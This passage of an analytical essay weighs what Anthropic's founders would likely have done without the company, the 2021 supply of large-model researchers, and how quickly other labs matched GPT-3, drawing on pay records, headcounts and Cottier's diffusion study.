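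What happened in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what Amodei would have done in 2020, when he had no company to protect. But the board's approach is evidence about whether he had rejected OpenAI or only its leaders. The board was offering more than he had asked for in 2020, since as chief executive he would have reported to it directly, and Altman had already gone. If Anthropic's leaders were excited, even briefly, their quarrel was largely with particular people, and a change of leadership at OpenAI in 2020 might have kept them. Sutskever's deposition is weak evidence for this, but it fits Amodei's own remark about not trusting someone.

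### The other founders' alternatives

Kaplan had the most secure alternative, his professorship. In Anthropic's filmed conversation he said that he had been a professor for about six years when he turned to AI, that he was bored with physics and that he wanted to spend more time with his friends. He also said that AI was advancing very quickly and needed capital, and that he didn't think he could continue the work as a physics professor. The transcript is garbled at that point, but this is the most natural reading. His existing arrangement avoided this problem because he kept his chair while OpenAI supplied the compute. Without Anthropic he would probably have continued like this for a time, spending the same share of his working week on frontier AI.

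Brown's record is the most informative, because he had already left OpenAI for Google once and come back. One founder recalls a colleague at OpenAI whose stated goal was to get Brown back. Hagey and Jin report that OpenAI dismissed between 10 and 20 percent of its 60 staff in 2017, including a future Anthropic co-founder. They do not name the person, but Brown's move to Google and back would fit. He had considered starting a company before he first joined OpenAI. An engineer with this history would most likely have stayed at OpenAI or gone back to Google, and would have built large models at either.

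Olah spent four years at Google Brain before OpenAI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He had left university in his first years to support a friend on trial, and then lived on a $100,000 fellowship for young people who skip college. A professorship was therefore a less natural option for him than for Kaplan, but he had shown he could work independently on a grant. Google was an obvious choice because he had done the same kind of research there.

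In the same interview, Olah described how he chooses what to work on. A researcher can pick problems that everyone agrees are important, but a success may then bring the result forward by a week or a month. Or the researcher can try to "beat the market" by working on things that others undervalue. Olah said that he usually tried to do the second, and that most researchers were not betting, as he was, that people could understand the inside of neural networks. Dario Amodei similarly said in 2022 that he knew of no other large, organised effort to work out step by step how language models produce their behaviour. Olah was judging his own importance and Amodei was describing his own company's work, so neither remark is independent evidence. Still, they suggest that OpenAI would have struggled to replace Olah, while Olah would have had no trouble continuing his research elsewhere.

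Daniela Amodei described her alternatives unusually plainly, but she was talking about when she left Stripe in 2018. She had worked on global health, including in East Africa, then on a congressional campaign and on Capitol Hill. She expected to return to international development, and also considered public health, politics and other technology companies. OpenAI appealed to her because it was an ambitious, poorly organised nonprofit. In 2021 she would probably have joined whatever her brother did next. Without him, she was the founder most likely to leave AI. She has said that she couldn't have trained GPT-2 or GPT-3, so if she had left, frontier AI development would have lost a manager of researchers rather than a researcher.

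In 2016, while working as a journalist, Clark offered to become his employer's full-time AI reporter for twice his salary. He knew the answer would be no, and he resigned the next morning. In 2021 he could have stayed in his policy job at OpenAI or done similar work at a research institute. He seems unlikely to have returned to general journalism, since he had left it over AI.

McCandlish's alternatives are the hardest to judge, because no clear statement about them is attributed to him. Kaplan helped recruit him into AI. He would probably have stayed at OpenAI or gone wherever Kaplan and Dario Amodei went.

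Dario Amodei had worked at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI, and either Google Brain or DeepMind would surely have hired him, but his own comments suggest he might not have gone. In the filmed conversation, the founder who seems to be Amodei said that unless you set up the company yourself, you end up repeating the mistakes that had alienated him from the technology industry. That sounds like someone who would have accepted a smaller organisation in order to run it, though the head of a successful company might be expected to say the same thing.

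### The first staff

Daniela Amodei told the Stanford audience that others came over shortly after the original seven. Their alternatives to Anthropic varied. Nicholas Joseph went on to lead pretraining at Anthropic, and his nearest alternative was the same kind of work at OpenAI. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, took charge of shaping Claude's character, a job that barely existed in 2021. Without Anthropic, she might have stayed in policy or returned to academic philosophy.

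Matuschak lists Catherine Olsson among the employees who left OpenAI to start Anthropic, but she had already moved to Google Brain by 2018, so OpenAI did not lose her in the split. She later became a lead author of interpretability research at Anthropic, as did Nelson Elhage, who had been a software engineer at Stripe. OpenAI did not need to replace Elhage, and without Anthropic he would probably have worked in ordinary software engineering. Anthropic's founding therefore added him to frontier research, whereas it only changed Joseph's employer.

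### Colleagues who left without joining Anthropic

The careers of similar people help check these guesses, because they made their choices without Anthropic or turned it down. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and co-wrote a 2018 paper with Christiano and Dario Amodei on training AI systems through debate. He left for DeepMind in 2019, more than a year before the split, and worked there on the safety of language models until 2024. He also wrote an internal memo there about building them. His case shows that a second frontier laboratory wanted people from this circle and would let them combine safety with large models. However, he had less reason than Dario Amodei to insist on running the laboratory.

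After leaving OpenAI in January 2021, Christiano founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which began with a handful of people doing theoretical work and trained no frontier models. Beth Barnes later left OpenAI to join him and started the project on testing dangerous capabilities that became METR, an independent evaluation group. Christiano had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences with Brown, Dario Amodei and Leike, so his outlook was close to theirs. His move shows that the reluctant founder's proposal was realistic, at least for people who didn't need to train large models.

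Such a nonprofit could still influence the laboratories. In the filmed conversation, Dario Amodei recalled that in late 2022 he and Christiano had discussed a policy that would require a developer to take stronger safety measures as its models passed certain thresholds. They thought the idea would spread more easily if it came from a third party. Christiano designed the policy, and Anthropic announced its own version within a month or two of Christiano's. Olah or Clark could have had a similar influence from outside a laboratory, but Brown's skills would have been largely wasted there.

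Leike moved in the opposite direction, to OpenAI. He was a respected safety researcher who thought in January 2021 that OpenAI was a reasonable place to work on alignment, and he stayed for more than three years. Staying at OpenAI was a good option for someone without the Amodeis' history with Altman and Brockman. This probably applies to Brown, McCandlish and most of the first staff, who had followed the siblings rather than quarrelled with the two men.

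This comparison is limited because it covers only four well-known safety specialists and would miss anyone who left AI for an unrelated job. They are also the minority. In a forum comment, Howie Lempel listed the people who oversaw OpenAI's safety work or led related teams and then went to Anthropic, including both Amodeis and Olah. The four who chose otherwise may have differed from the start, for example by preferring theory to experiments. Their choices are better evidence for what Olah might have done than for Brown. Radford, who stayed at OpenAI, may be a better comparison for Brown.

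Still, none of the four went back to a university or gave up AI, and the two who took jobs at other companies chose frontier laboratories. Together with the founders' own careers, this suggests that most of the group's model-building ability would have stayed at the frontier without Anthropic. Brown and McCandlish would very likely have gone on training large models somewhere, unless one of them was the founder who wanted a nonprofit. Kaplan would have done so part-time. The people most likely to leave the frontier worked in management, policy or safety research.

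The table covers the case in which the group failed to raise money for a laboratory and Altman did not meet Dario Amodei's terms. If he had met them, all seven would probably have stayed at OpenAI for a while.

| Founder | Likely options, most likely first | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Small research organisation of his own; Google Brain or DeepMind | Firm that he would have left OpenAI; weak on where he would have gone |
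| Daniela Amodei | Whatever her brother did next; management at another technology company; global health or politics | Moderate: she named the last three as options in 2018 |
| Tom Brown | OpenAI; Google; a start-up | Moderate: he had left for Google once and returned |
| Jared Kaplan | Johns Hopkins, with consulting for OpenAI or another laboratory | Firm that the post was open to him; moderate that he would have kept consulting |
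| Sam McCandlish | OpenAI; wherever Kaplan or Dario Amodei went | Weak: no statement about alternatives bears his name |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain or DeepMind; OpenAI; a safety nonprofit | Moderate: four years at Google Brain, and earlier independent work on a grant |
| Jack Clark | Policy work at OpenAI; a research institute | Weak: his earlier career shows commitment to AI but not to any employer |

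## The supply of large-model researchers in 2021

Most of the founding group would probably have gone on building models somewhere, so OpenAI's loss depended on whom it could hire in their place. By early 2021 thousands of people had research training in machine learning, and universities were training more every year. Very few had run a training job close to the size of GPT-3's. Higher pay could attract more trained researchers within a year or two, but they could get that experience at only a handful of employers.

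### Doctorates, professors and engineers

The most consistent counts come from an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, 195 people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2021, up from 153 in 2020 and 180 in 2019. They made up 65.4 percent of that year's AI doctorates, which puts the total at just under 300. In 2010 the share going to industry was 44.4 percent, according to the Computing Research Association's *The AI Index* (2021).

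These counts are too low, because not every department answers the survey. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* puts the response rate at between 61 and 83 percent. If the missing departments were like the others, the true total for 2021 was between about 360 and 490. They were probably smaller on average, so the total was probably nearer the low end. The definition of an AI doctorate also changes. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* gives AI's share of new American computer science doctorates in 2020 as 21 percent, while the 2023 edition gives 14.9 percent for the same year. Neither edition counts graduates from Europe or China.

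Even the lowest figure is much larger than the number of people OpenAI lost. Filling ten vacancies would have taken about 5 percent of the new AI PhDs who entered North American industry in 2021. A new graduate could not do Tom Brown's job, but there were enough people to fill OpenAI's junior posts.

The number of doctorates responds slowly to pay because a student drawn by high salaries takes about five years to finish. North American universities awarded 1,893 computer science doctorates in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2012, so the number of AI doctorates grew mainly because more students chose AI over other specialties. The number of new computer science bachelor's graduates grew much faster, reaching 33,059 in 2021, nearly four times the 2012 figure, according to Stanford HAI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* found that leading universities had roughly doubled the number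 of undergraduate courses on building or deploying AI models in four years. Many software engineers therefore already knew the basics.

Professors were another source, but few moved. The Computing Research Association counted 42 AI academics who left North American universities for industry in 2018 and 33 in 2019. The financial incentive to leave was strong. The median full professor of computer science in the United States earned about $176,000 for nine months in 2021, less than half of what OpenAI had paid Dario Amodei in 2018. But many professors had probably received no such offer, and some could do paid part-time work, as Kaplan did, while keeping their professorships.

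### How many people the laboratories employed

DeepMind is the only large laboratory whose growth outsiders can follow for several years. A Business Insider article quotes a job advertisement in which DeepMind said it had grown from 70 to over 350 people in two and a half years. A later Business Insider article, *DeepMind's CEO told Prince Harry his AI lab now employs 700 staff* (2017), reports that more than 400 of the 700 had doctorates. By 2020 DeepMind had about 1,000 staff.

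DeepMind added roughly 350 people in 2017, about three times the number of new AI PhDs who entered North American industry that year. Not all of them were researchers, and many came from Europe, but a lab with enough money could hire on that scale.

OpenAI was much smaller, with around 100 people when it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Google published no separate headcount for Google Brain.

### What OpenAI and DeepMind paid

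American nonprofits must name their best-paid staff in a yearly tax return, Form 990. ProPublica's database entry *Openai Inc* gives figures from OpenAI's returns from 2016 onward. The returns list three of the eleven people who left for Anthropic, each in a single year. Dario Amodei earned $384,167 in 2018. Olah earned $286,073 from the nonprofit and $133,485 from related organisations in 2019, about $420,000 in all. Askell, listed under another surname, earned $190,289 in 2020.

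Each of them appears only once, so the best record of pay growth is John Schulman's. Schulman, a senior researcher who had co-founded OpenAI, was paid $275,000 in 2016, $718,728 in 2017, $541,667 in 2018 and about $467,000 in 2019. Ilya Sutskever's pay fell further, from $1.9 million in 2016 to $748,908 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018.

OpenAI's tax returns are not good evidence that researchers' pay was falling. Cade Metz of the New York Times, who first drew attention to the returns, notes in the copy of his article on dagblog that the 2016 sums included signing bonuses. The for-profit arm also changed which staff the nonprofit paid. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the nonprofit reported only 11 employees, so its list of the best paid covered only a few people who remained on its payroll. Staff of the for-profit arm could also receive a share of its future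 profits, which doesn't appear as salary.

DeepMind's British accounts, by contrast, cover all its staff but name nobody. The largest expense is "staff costs and other related costs", which Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* describes as payroll, travel, office hardware and software, and presumably shares. The accounts do not give staff numbers, since DeepMind's people work under contract to other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. The headcounts below come from the press. The 2018 count is the number of LinkedIn members who named DeepMind as their employer in 2019, as reported by eFinancialCareers (2019). The 2016 count is inferred from Hassabis's remark that staff had doubled to 700 in a year. The costs come from eFinancialCareers, The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* and TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable*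 (2021).

| Year | Staff and related costs | Approximate headcount | Cost per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £105m | 350 | £300,000 |
| 2017 | £200m | 700 | £286,000 |
| 2018 | £398m | 838 | £475,000 |
| 2019 | £468m | 1,000 | £468,000 |
| 2020 | £467m | 1,000 | £467,000 |

DeepMind's cost per head rose by about 56 percent between 2016 and 2019, with nearly all of the increase in 2018, and then stopped rising. Part of the jump comes from dividing each year's costs by the number of staff at the end of the year, which understates the 2017 figure because half of that year's staff had only just arrived. The average of £467,000 is also a poor guide to what a typical researcher earned. TechTalks notes that only a small percentage of DeepMind's employees were highly paid scientists and engineers, and The Standard puts the pay of the best known at more than $1 million a year.

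The next year's figure is even less reliable as a measure of pay, because staff and related costs doubled and then fell by 39 percent within two years, while researchers' market value did not. These costs rose to £969.4 million in 2021 and fell to £594.5 million in 2022, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023). The directors attributed the fall to lower staff costs, including share-based pay. DeepMind reported a year later that the costs had risen again to £826.2 million in 2023.

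### Why rising pay does not measure scarcity

Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, attributed the high salaries to few people understanding the technology and thousands of companies wanting them. These are separate causes, and we can't distinguish them from pay alone. If pay rose by 10 percent and the elasticity of labour demand, e_D, is 1, the supply-and-demand formula gives different results depending on the elasticity of supply, e_S. If e_S is 0.2, employers must have wanted 12 percent more people at the old pay, and employment grew by 2 percent. If e_S is 2, the same pay rise means they must have wanted 30 percent more, and employment grew by 20 percent.

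If only demand changed, e_S can be estimated from employment data as the growth in employment divided by the growth in pay. DeepMind's headcount grew from about 350 to 1,000 between 2016 and 2019, while its cost per head rose from £300,000 to £468,000. In logarithms, which suit large changes better than percentages, these increases are 1.05 and 0.44, so e_S is 2.4. Starting in 2017 instead gives 0.7, or 1.9 if each year's headcount is the average of the staff at its start and end. Between 2018 and 2020 DeepMind's headcount grew with no increase in cost per head, which would make e_S infinite.

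These results are too unstable to use alone, and they are biased in different directions. More people wanted to work in AI each year at any given salary, partly because DeepMind's own successes had made the field attractive. Some of the hiring would therefore have happened without a pay rise, which makes the estimates too high. They are also too high for the field as a whole, because a single employer can hire from its rivals without adding to the total number of researchers. But DeepMind may have hired more senior people over time. If so, pay for a comparable researcher rose less than the table implies, and the estimates are too low. I think the evidence shows that the supply of trained researchers responded noticeably to pay over two or three years.

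### People who had run a very large training job

Five organisations are known to have trained a model of more than ten billion parameters by early 2021: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and DeepMind. DeepMind trained its 280-billion-parameter Gopher in late 2020 but did not make it public until a year later.

The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, including eight of the eleven people who left for Anthropic. Most of the 31 did not train the model. Some tested it, and others, such as Clark and Askell, studied its social effects. The paper credits seven authors with building the large-scale models and the training infrastructure. Of these, Brown, Mann and Dario Amodei went to Anthropic, while the other four, including Nick Ryder and Prafulla Dhariwal, did not.

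If each of the five organisations had between 7 and 20 people with that kind of hands-on experience, the total was between 35 and 100. Chinese companies were also training very large models by the spring of 2021, which might add a few dozen. A fair estimate for the world is 40 to 150 people, but it could be wrong by a factor of two, because author lists leave out some of the engineers who kept the machines running, include people who never touched the training code, and miss unpublished projects. Only OpenAI and DeepMind are known to have finished a model of more than 100 billion parameters in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, and probably fewer than 40 people had that narrower experience.

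OpenAI lost three of the seven engineers it had credited, but those three were 2 to 8 percent of the people worldwide with comparable experience. Nearly all the others with that experience already worked for a competitor of OpenAI.

### How newcomers learned

Outsiders could learn the ideas quickly, as Kaplan and Brown had done. OpenAI ran a Scholars Program, which mentored people from underrepresented groups and ended with an open-source project. The scaling laws and the design of GPT-3 were public. Nvidia released Megatron-LM, a program for splitting a large model across many chips, in 2019, and Microsoft released a similar tool, DeepSpeed, in 2020. A good software engineer could read the papers and code in a few months and train a small model on a rented machine.

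Until more companies bought enough compute, people could learn to train models at full scale only at the few employers that had it. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, which would take a single chip sustaining 10^14 operations a second about a century. Some faults also appear only in large runs. A chip may fail halfway through, or the model's error may suddenly climb after weeks of steady progress, and the engineers must decide whether to go back to a saved copy or change the settings. Someone who has trained only small models has never made that decision with millions of dollars at stake.

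### Contracts and visas

California does not enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining or starting a competitor for some time after they leave. OpenAI, Google Brain and much of Facebook's AI research were in California. The founding group could therefore start a rival company within weeks of resigning, and OpenAI could recruit from Google just as fast.

British employers use noncompete clauses, and English courts enforce them if they go no further than the employer reasonably needs. Press reports in 2025 described contracts that kept some DeepMind staff in London from joining rivals for up to a year, on full pay. It is unclear how common these terms were in 2021. A researcher bound by them might have had to wait six months or a year to move from DeepMind to OpenAI.

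Immigration rules probably mattered too. According to Stanford HAI, international students earned 68.6 percent of North American computer science doctorates in 2021, and many of them needed an employer to sponsor a visa before they could stay or change jobs. A rich laboratory could sponsor visas more easily than a start-up could.

### A range for the elasticity of supply

For people trained in machine learning, a supply elasticity of 0.3 to 1 within a year seems reasonable. Universities couldn't train more researchers that quickly, but laboratories could attract academics, new graduates and researchers from other industries. Over three to five years, 1.5 to 3 is more plausible. The upper half of that range is higher than most of the DeepMind calculations because those cover only two or three years, which gives students little time to change fields. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at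 DeepMind?* estimates that DeepMind's staff doubled from 1,917 in mid-2023 to 4,013 in early 2026, which is consistent with a fairly elastic supply. But pay offers also rose steeply in those years, and the estimates begin after DeepMind's merger with Google Brain.

The supply elasticity of people with experience of very large training runs was probably between 0 and 0.2 within a year. Higher pay could move them between laboratories, but it could increase their number only by bringing back the few who had left the field. Over several years the elasticity may have been 0.5 to 2, but that range is a guess because no data on this group exist.

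The table applies the supply-and-demand formula to ten departures from the field, again with e_D set to 1. It counts only posts and ignores differences in quality.

| Group | Period | Elasticity of supply | Posts lost when ten people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in machine learning | Within a year | 0.3 to 1 | 5 to 8 |
| Trained in machine learning | Three to five years | 1.5 to 3 | 2.5 to 4 |
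| Experienced in very large runs | Within a year | 0 to 0.2 | 8 to 10 |
| Experienced in very large runs | Three to five years | 0.5 to 2 | 3 to 7 |

These ranges describe the whole field. OpenAI alone faced a more elastic supply, because it could recruit from Google or Facebook.

The figures for experienced people also leave out the main way their number grew, which was newcomers working on very large training jobs. If five organisations each ran two such jobs a year, with five newcomers on each, 50 more people would have the experience after a year, even if pay had not changed. Because this growth depended on spending on compute, OpenAI was better placed than almost any other employer to train replacements itself. It had Microsoft's supercomputers and at least some of GPT-3's remaining engineers to teach newcomers.

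## How long other teams took to match GPT-3

The time other teams took to match GPT-3 is a rough measure of how rare the founding group's skills were, because those teams had to learn to train very large models without the people who built GPT-3. If several teams could produce a similar model within a year or two, OpenAI had many possible recruits to replace the people who left, who would have been close to irreplaceable if hardly anyone could.

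### Thirteen models in 27 months

Ben Cottier timed these efforts in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), which he wrote for the non-profit research group Rethink Priorities. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if its developers had trained it to predict text, every parameter took part in every prediction, and training took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations, about a third of GPT-3's total. He searched for every such model made public by 1 September 2022 and found 13, including GPT-3. He also studied nine models closely, read their papers, questioned people who had worked on large models and gave a confidence level for most of his conclusions.

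The other 12 came from ten companies or partnerships.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperClova | Naver, South Korea | 204 | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 | August 2021 |
| LaMDA-PT | Google | 137 | September 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | October 2021 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 245 | October 2021 |
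| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | December 2021 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | 260 | December 2021 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | March 2022 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta (formerly Facebook) | 175 | May 2022 |
| BLOOM | BigScience, led by the company Hugging Face | 176 | July 2022 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, China | 130 | August 2022 |

Cottier puts the lag after GPT-3's publication in May 2020 at 7 months for Gopher, about 18 for PaLM and 23 for OPT-175B. He counts to the end of training for Gopher and PaLM, but to publication for OPT. Meta finished training OPT about four months before publishing it, so its lag to the end of training was about 19 months. OpenAI had also finished GPT-3 well before publishing it. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that this delay was seven months. If that is right, DeepMind finished Gopher about 14 months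 after OpenAI finished GPT-3, and Meta finished OPT about 26 months after.

Some of the 12 were also worse than GPT-3. Cottier thought LaMDA-PT probably was, and gave HyperClova a 50 percent chance of being at least as good. He first counted OPT as a replication because it was about 2 percent less accurate across 14 tests, but in January 2023 he added a note accepting that OPT and BLOOM were very likely significantly weaker overall. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how good a model is. PanGu-alpha, from Huawei and several Chinese partners, had 207 billion, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion fragments of text, against 300 billion for GPT-3, and Cottier left it off the list. The models most clearly better than GPT-3 were Gopher, PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG, all from companies with enormous resources.

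The list also leaves out models that nobody announced, such as the ones Anthropic was training by then, and organisations that could have built one but never tried. The second omission matters more. Rethink Priorities concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and compute they needed, but were held back because they did not see how useful such models would be or how predictably they improved with size. For everyone else the main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise. A lag of 18 or 23 months therefore includes a long period when the company had not decided to build the model or had not agreed to pay for it.

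### How much work it took once a team started

Cottier estimated that the GPT-3 project took a core team of 25 people 92 days from its start to a trained model, and that Meta's OPT project took 11 people 78 days. That is roughly 2,300 person-days for GPT-3 and 860 for OPT. He counted people who built the model or measured its performance but not those who only studied its social effects, so his count for GPT-3 is lower than the paper's 31 authors.

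| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute cost including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 | 11 |

Most of the fall in cost came from better chips. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100, and Meta used its successor, the A100, which has two and a half times the peak speed and, in the version Meta used, more than twice the memory. Meta also seems to have used its chips more efficiently, reporting 47 percent of their theoretical speed, against 21 percent for GPT-3. Laboratories measure this differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no clear sign that Meta's smaller, less experienced team ran its machines less efficiently than OpenAI's. Meta's team had help that OpenAI lacked, above all Nvidia's Megatron-LM, a program that AI21 Labs, BigScience and Microsoft's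 team also built on.

Meta also published its engineers' logbook, a rare record of what a new team found difficult. The final run used 992 A100 chips. Its roughly 33 days of computing took about two months because machines kept failing. The engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 of the computers that held the chips. Several times the model's error suddenly jumped. They usually went back to a copy saved before the jump and continued with a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far the parameters move after each batch of text. Partway through the run, they also switched to a different method of adjusting the parameters, but progress stalled and they switched back.

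Someone who had trained GPT-3 would have met these problems before. Meta's staff solved them in weeks but lost computing time, and the repeated repairs may partly explain why OPT was weaker than GPT-3. Cottier estimated that a core team needs at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more, such as four people with six months each, and that some of it must be in debugging and efficiency. By 2021 many more people had experience at that scale than at GPT-3's, because GPT-2 had passed a billion parameters in 2019 and several companies had followed.

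A researcher who trained large models at a safety laboratory gave Cottier a more demanding list of requirements: experts in distributed training, experts in machine learning, and enough compute for several attempts, since the first would probably fail. The researcher thought universities were short of engineers to build the software because the work does not suit a doctoral student's career. None of the 13 models came from a university working alone.

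### The volunteers who stopped at 20 billion

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of online volunteers who wanted to make a public copy of GPT-3. Most of the early members came from outside academic machine learning. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) reported in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that the group had trained a model of 20 billion parameters, to their knowledge the largest of its kind that anyone could download at the time. This suggests that skill was not the main barrier. Sid Black, who did the most work, said that he and Stella Biderman were its two biggest contributors. GPT-NeoX-20B performed clearly worse than GPT-3, as expected from a model trained with between a sixth and a third of the compute.

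Evidence from the time suggests that the group stopped at 20 billion parameters mostly because it lacked chips, though a participant has since claimed that this was partly a choice. According to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, the group calculated that training a GPT-3-like model would take more than two years on the chips Google lent it for free. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, then offered hardware in return for an open model of that kind for its customers. Both sides were still aiming for GPT-3's scale then. Cottier attributes the smaller result to CoreWeave's limited budget and a worldwide chip shortage. A deliberate choice would better explain why the group did not go on to 175 billion later, after Meta had released its own copy of GPT-3 and DeepMind had shown that such a large model was a poor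 use of compute.

Black thought there was a 40 to 50 percent chance that his team already had the skill to match GPT-3 and lacked only the machines. Cottier considered that overconfident, since a longer run would have brought problems the team had never seen, but he still put the chance above 20 percent. Biderman told Cottier that the volunteers had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the founding group's knowledge evidently spread through conversation, so outsiders were less self-sufficient than they looked, but OpenAI's new recruits could have learned in the same way.

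### What experience was worth in compute

Cottier also tried to express skill and money on one scale. Suppose a team has a budget B for computing. Only part of it pays for the final training run, because experiments and failed attempts use up the rest. Let K be total compute divided by the compute of the final run. If half of everything goes on experiments, K is 2. Let P be the price of renting enough chips to do one unit of arithmetic at their theoretical top speed. Nobody reaches that speed, so let U be the fraction a team does reach, its hardware utilisation. Let D be the price the team pays as a fraction of the normal rental price, which is lower for a company that owns its machines or signs a long contract. The compute Q that the team can afford for its final run is then

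Q = (B / P) × U / (K × D).

Cottier calls U/(K × D) the talent factor. Renting A100 chips for GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 operations would cost about $816,000 if the chips ran at full speed. To train a model of GPT-3's size, a team needs a talent factor equal to that cost divided by its budget, which is about 0.82 for a team with $1 million and 0.08 for a team with $10 million.

| Budget | Factor needed | Team that could reach it | U | K | D | Its factor |
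|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | A leading laboratory with its own machines | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| $3 million | 0.27 | A start-up with four engineers who each have a year's experience | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| $10 million | 0.08 | Four people with two years' experience between them | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

The name "talent factor" is misleading, because D depends mainly on who owns the machines. This matters for OpenAI, which kept its access to Microsoft's computers no matter who left. If D is 0.3 for everybody, replacing the leading laboratory's team with novices raises the computing cost of training a copy of GPT-3 from about $1 million to about $4.1 million. The difference in dollars would have been several times larger in 2020, when chips were less efficient, but still small beside the $1 billion that Microsoft had invested.

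GPT-NeoX is one check on the equation. By their own figures, Black and colleagues reached a utilisation of about 0.38 and spent about a third of their compute on preliminary work, so K was 1.5 and U/K was 0.25, the same as for Cottier's leading laboratory. The team matched that laboratory partly because a model of 20 billion parameters is easier to run than one of 175 billion. It had also already trained several smaller models, and Biderman said that it "probably got a bit lucky" with so little testing.

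Cottier was 70 percent confident in the equation, allowing for an error of up to a factor of two in either direction. The equation's bigger weakness for judging replaceability is that it assumes skill and compute are substitutes, which Whitfill and Wu's data could not settle. A team that cannot work out why its training run keeps failing will not succeed with five times the compute. The equation also leaves out time, and a laboratory that takes two extra months over each model may lose its lead without spending much more. Within those limits, it suggests that a well-funded employer could have made up for a good deal of inexperience with more compute when copying a known design.

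### DeepMind corrects the scaling laws

The founding group had also helped develop the theory that developers used to decide what to build. Five of the ten people who wrote "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) later went to Anthropic: Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown and Dario Amodei. The paper recommended using most of any increase in compute to train a larger model, and the rest to train on more text. With ten times the compute, it recommended a model about 5.4 times larger and only about 1.9 times as much text.

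In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported that Kaplan's team at OpenAI had been wrong about how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that the two should grow at the same rate, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the compute. The error came partly from how the OpenAI team had set the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the best schedule depends on the run's length. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which distorted their comparison between long and short runs.

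DeepMind's formula for a model's error L, given N parameters and D fragments of training text (a different D from Cottier's discount), is approximately

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The first term is error that no model can remove. The second is due to the model's limited size and the third to the limited amount of text. For GPT-3, with N at 175 billion and D at 300 billion, the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25. GPT-3 was therefore much too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so Cottier could look for the model that has the same predicted error but needs the least compute. That model has about 15 billion parameters, is trained on 1.2 trillion fragments of text, and needs a third of GPT-3's compute. In his equation, the talent factor for a $1 million budget falls from 0.82 to about 0.27, which his start-up could reach.

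Hoffmann's team tested the idea by training Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) and about four and a half times as much text. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher.

The Hoffmann team's result is the best evidence that researchers elsewhere could improve on the founding group's science as well as repeat its engineering. But it came 26 months after the first scaling paper, and in that time developers including DeepMind and Google trained very large models on too little text. Hoffmann's team also had a large advantage, because Kaplan and his colleagues had already shown that a model's error follows simple formulas and which quantities belong in them.

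### Whether anyone else would have scaled so soon

Matching GPT-3 is much easier than building it first. A team that has read the paper knows the model's size, training settings and mix of training text, and most importantly, it knows that the result will be worth having. It can also show its managers what a competitor has done. So we can't tell from the 12 later models when somebody would have built a comparable model without OpenAI's example.

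One critic of Anthropic has called its founders "moderate accelerationists", people who sped up AI while believing they were making it safer. The criticism draws heavily on the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Hao reports that Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand V100 chips, and that Dario Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train a single language model. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei insisted, and later argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. His group also believed that someone else would soon build such a model if they held back.

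The critic doubts that anyone would have. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, urged his division after GPT-3 to pool its compute for one giant model, but executives would not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Facebook asked for similar resources and had to find their own. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for the technology without clearly explaining what it would be good for. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not put unlimited sums into scaling until after ChatGPT. The critic infers that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

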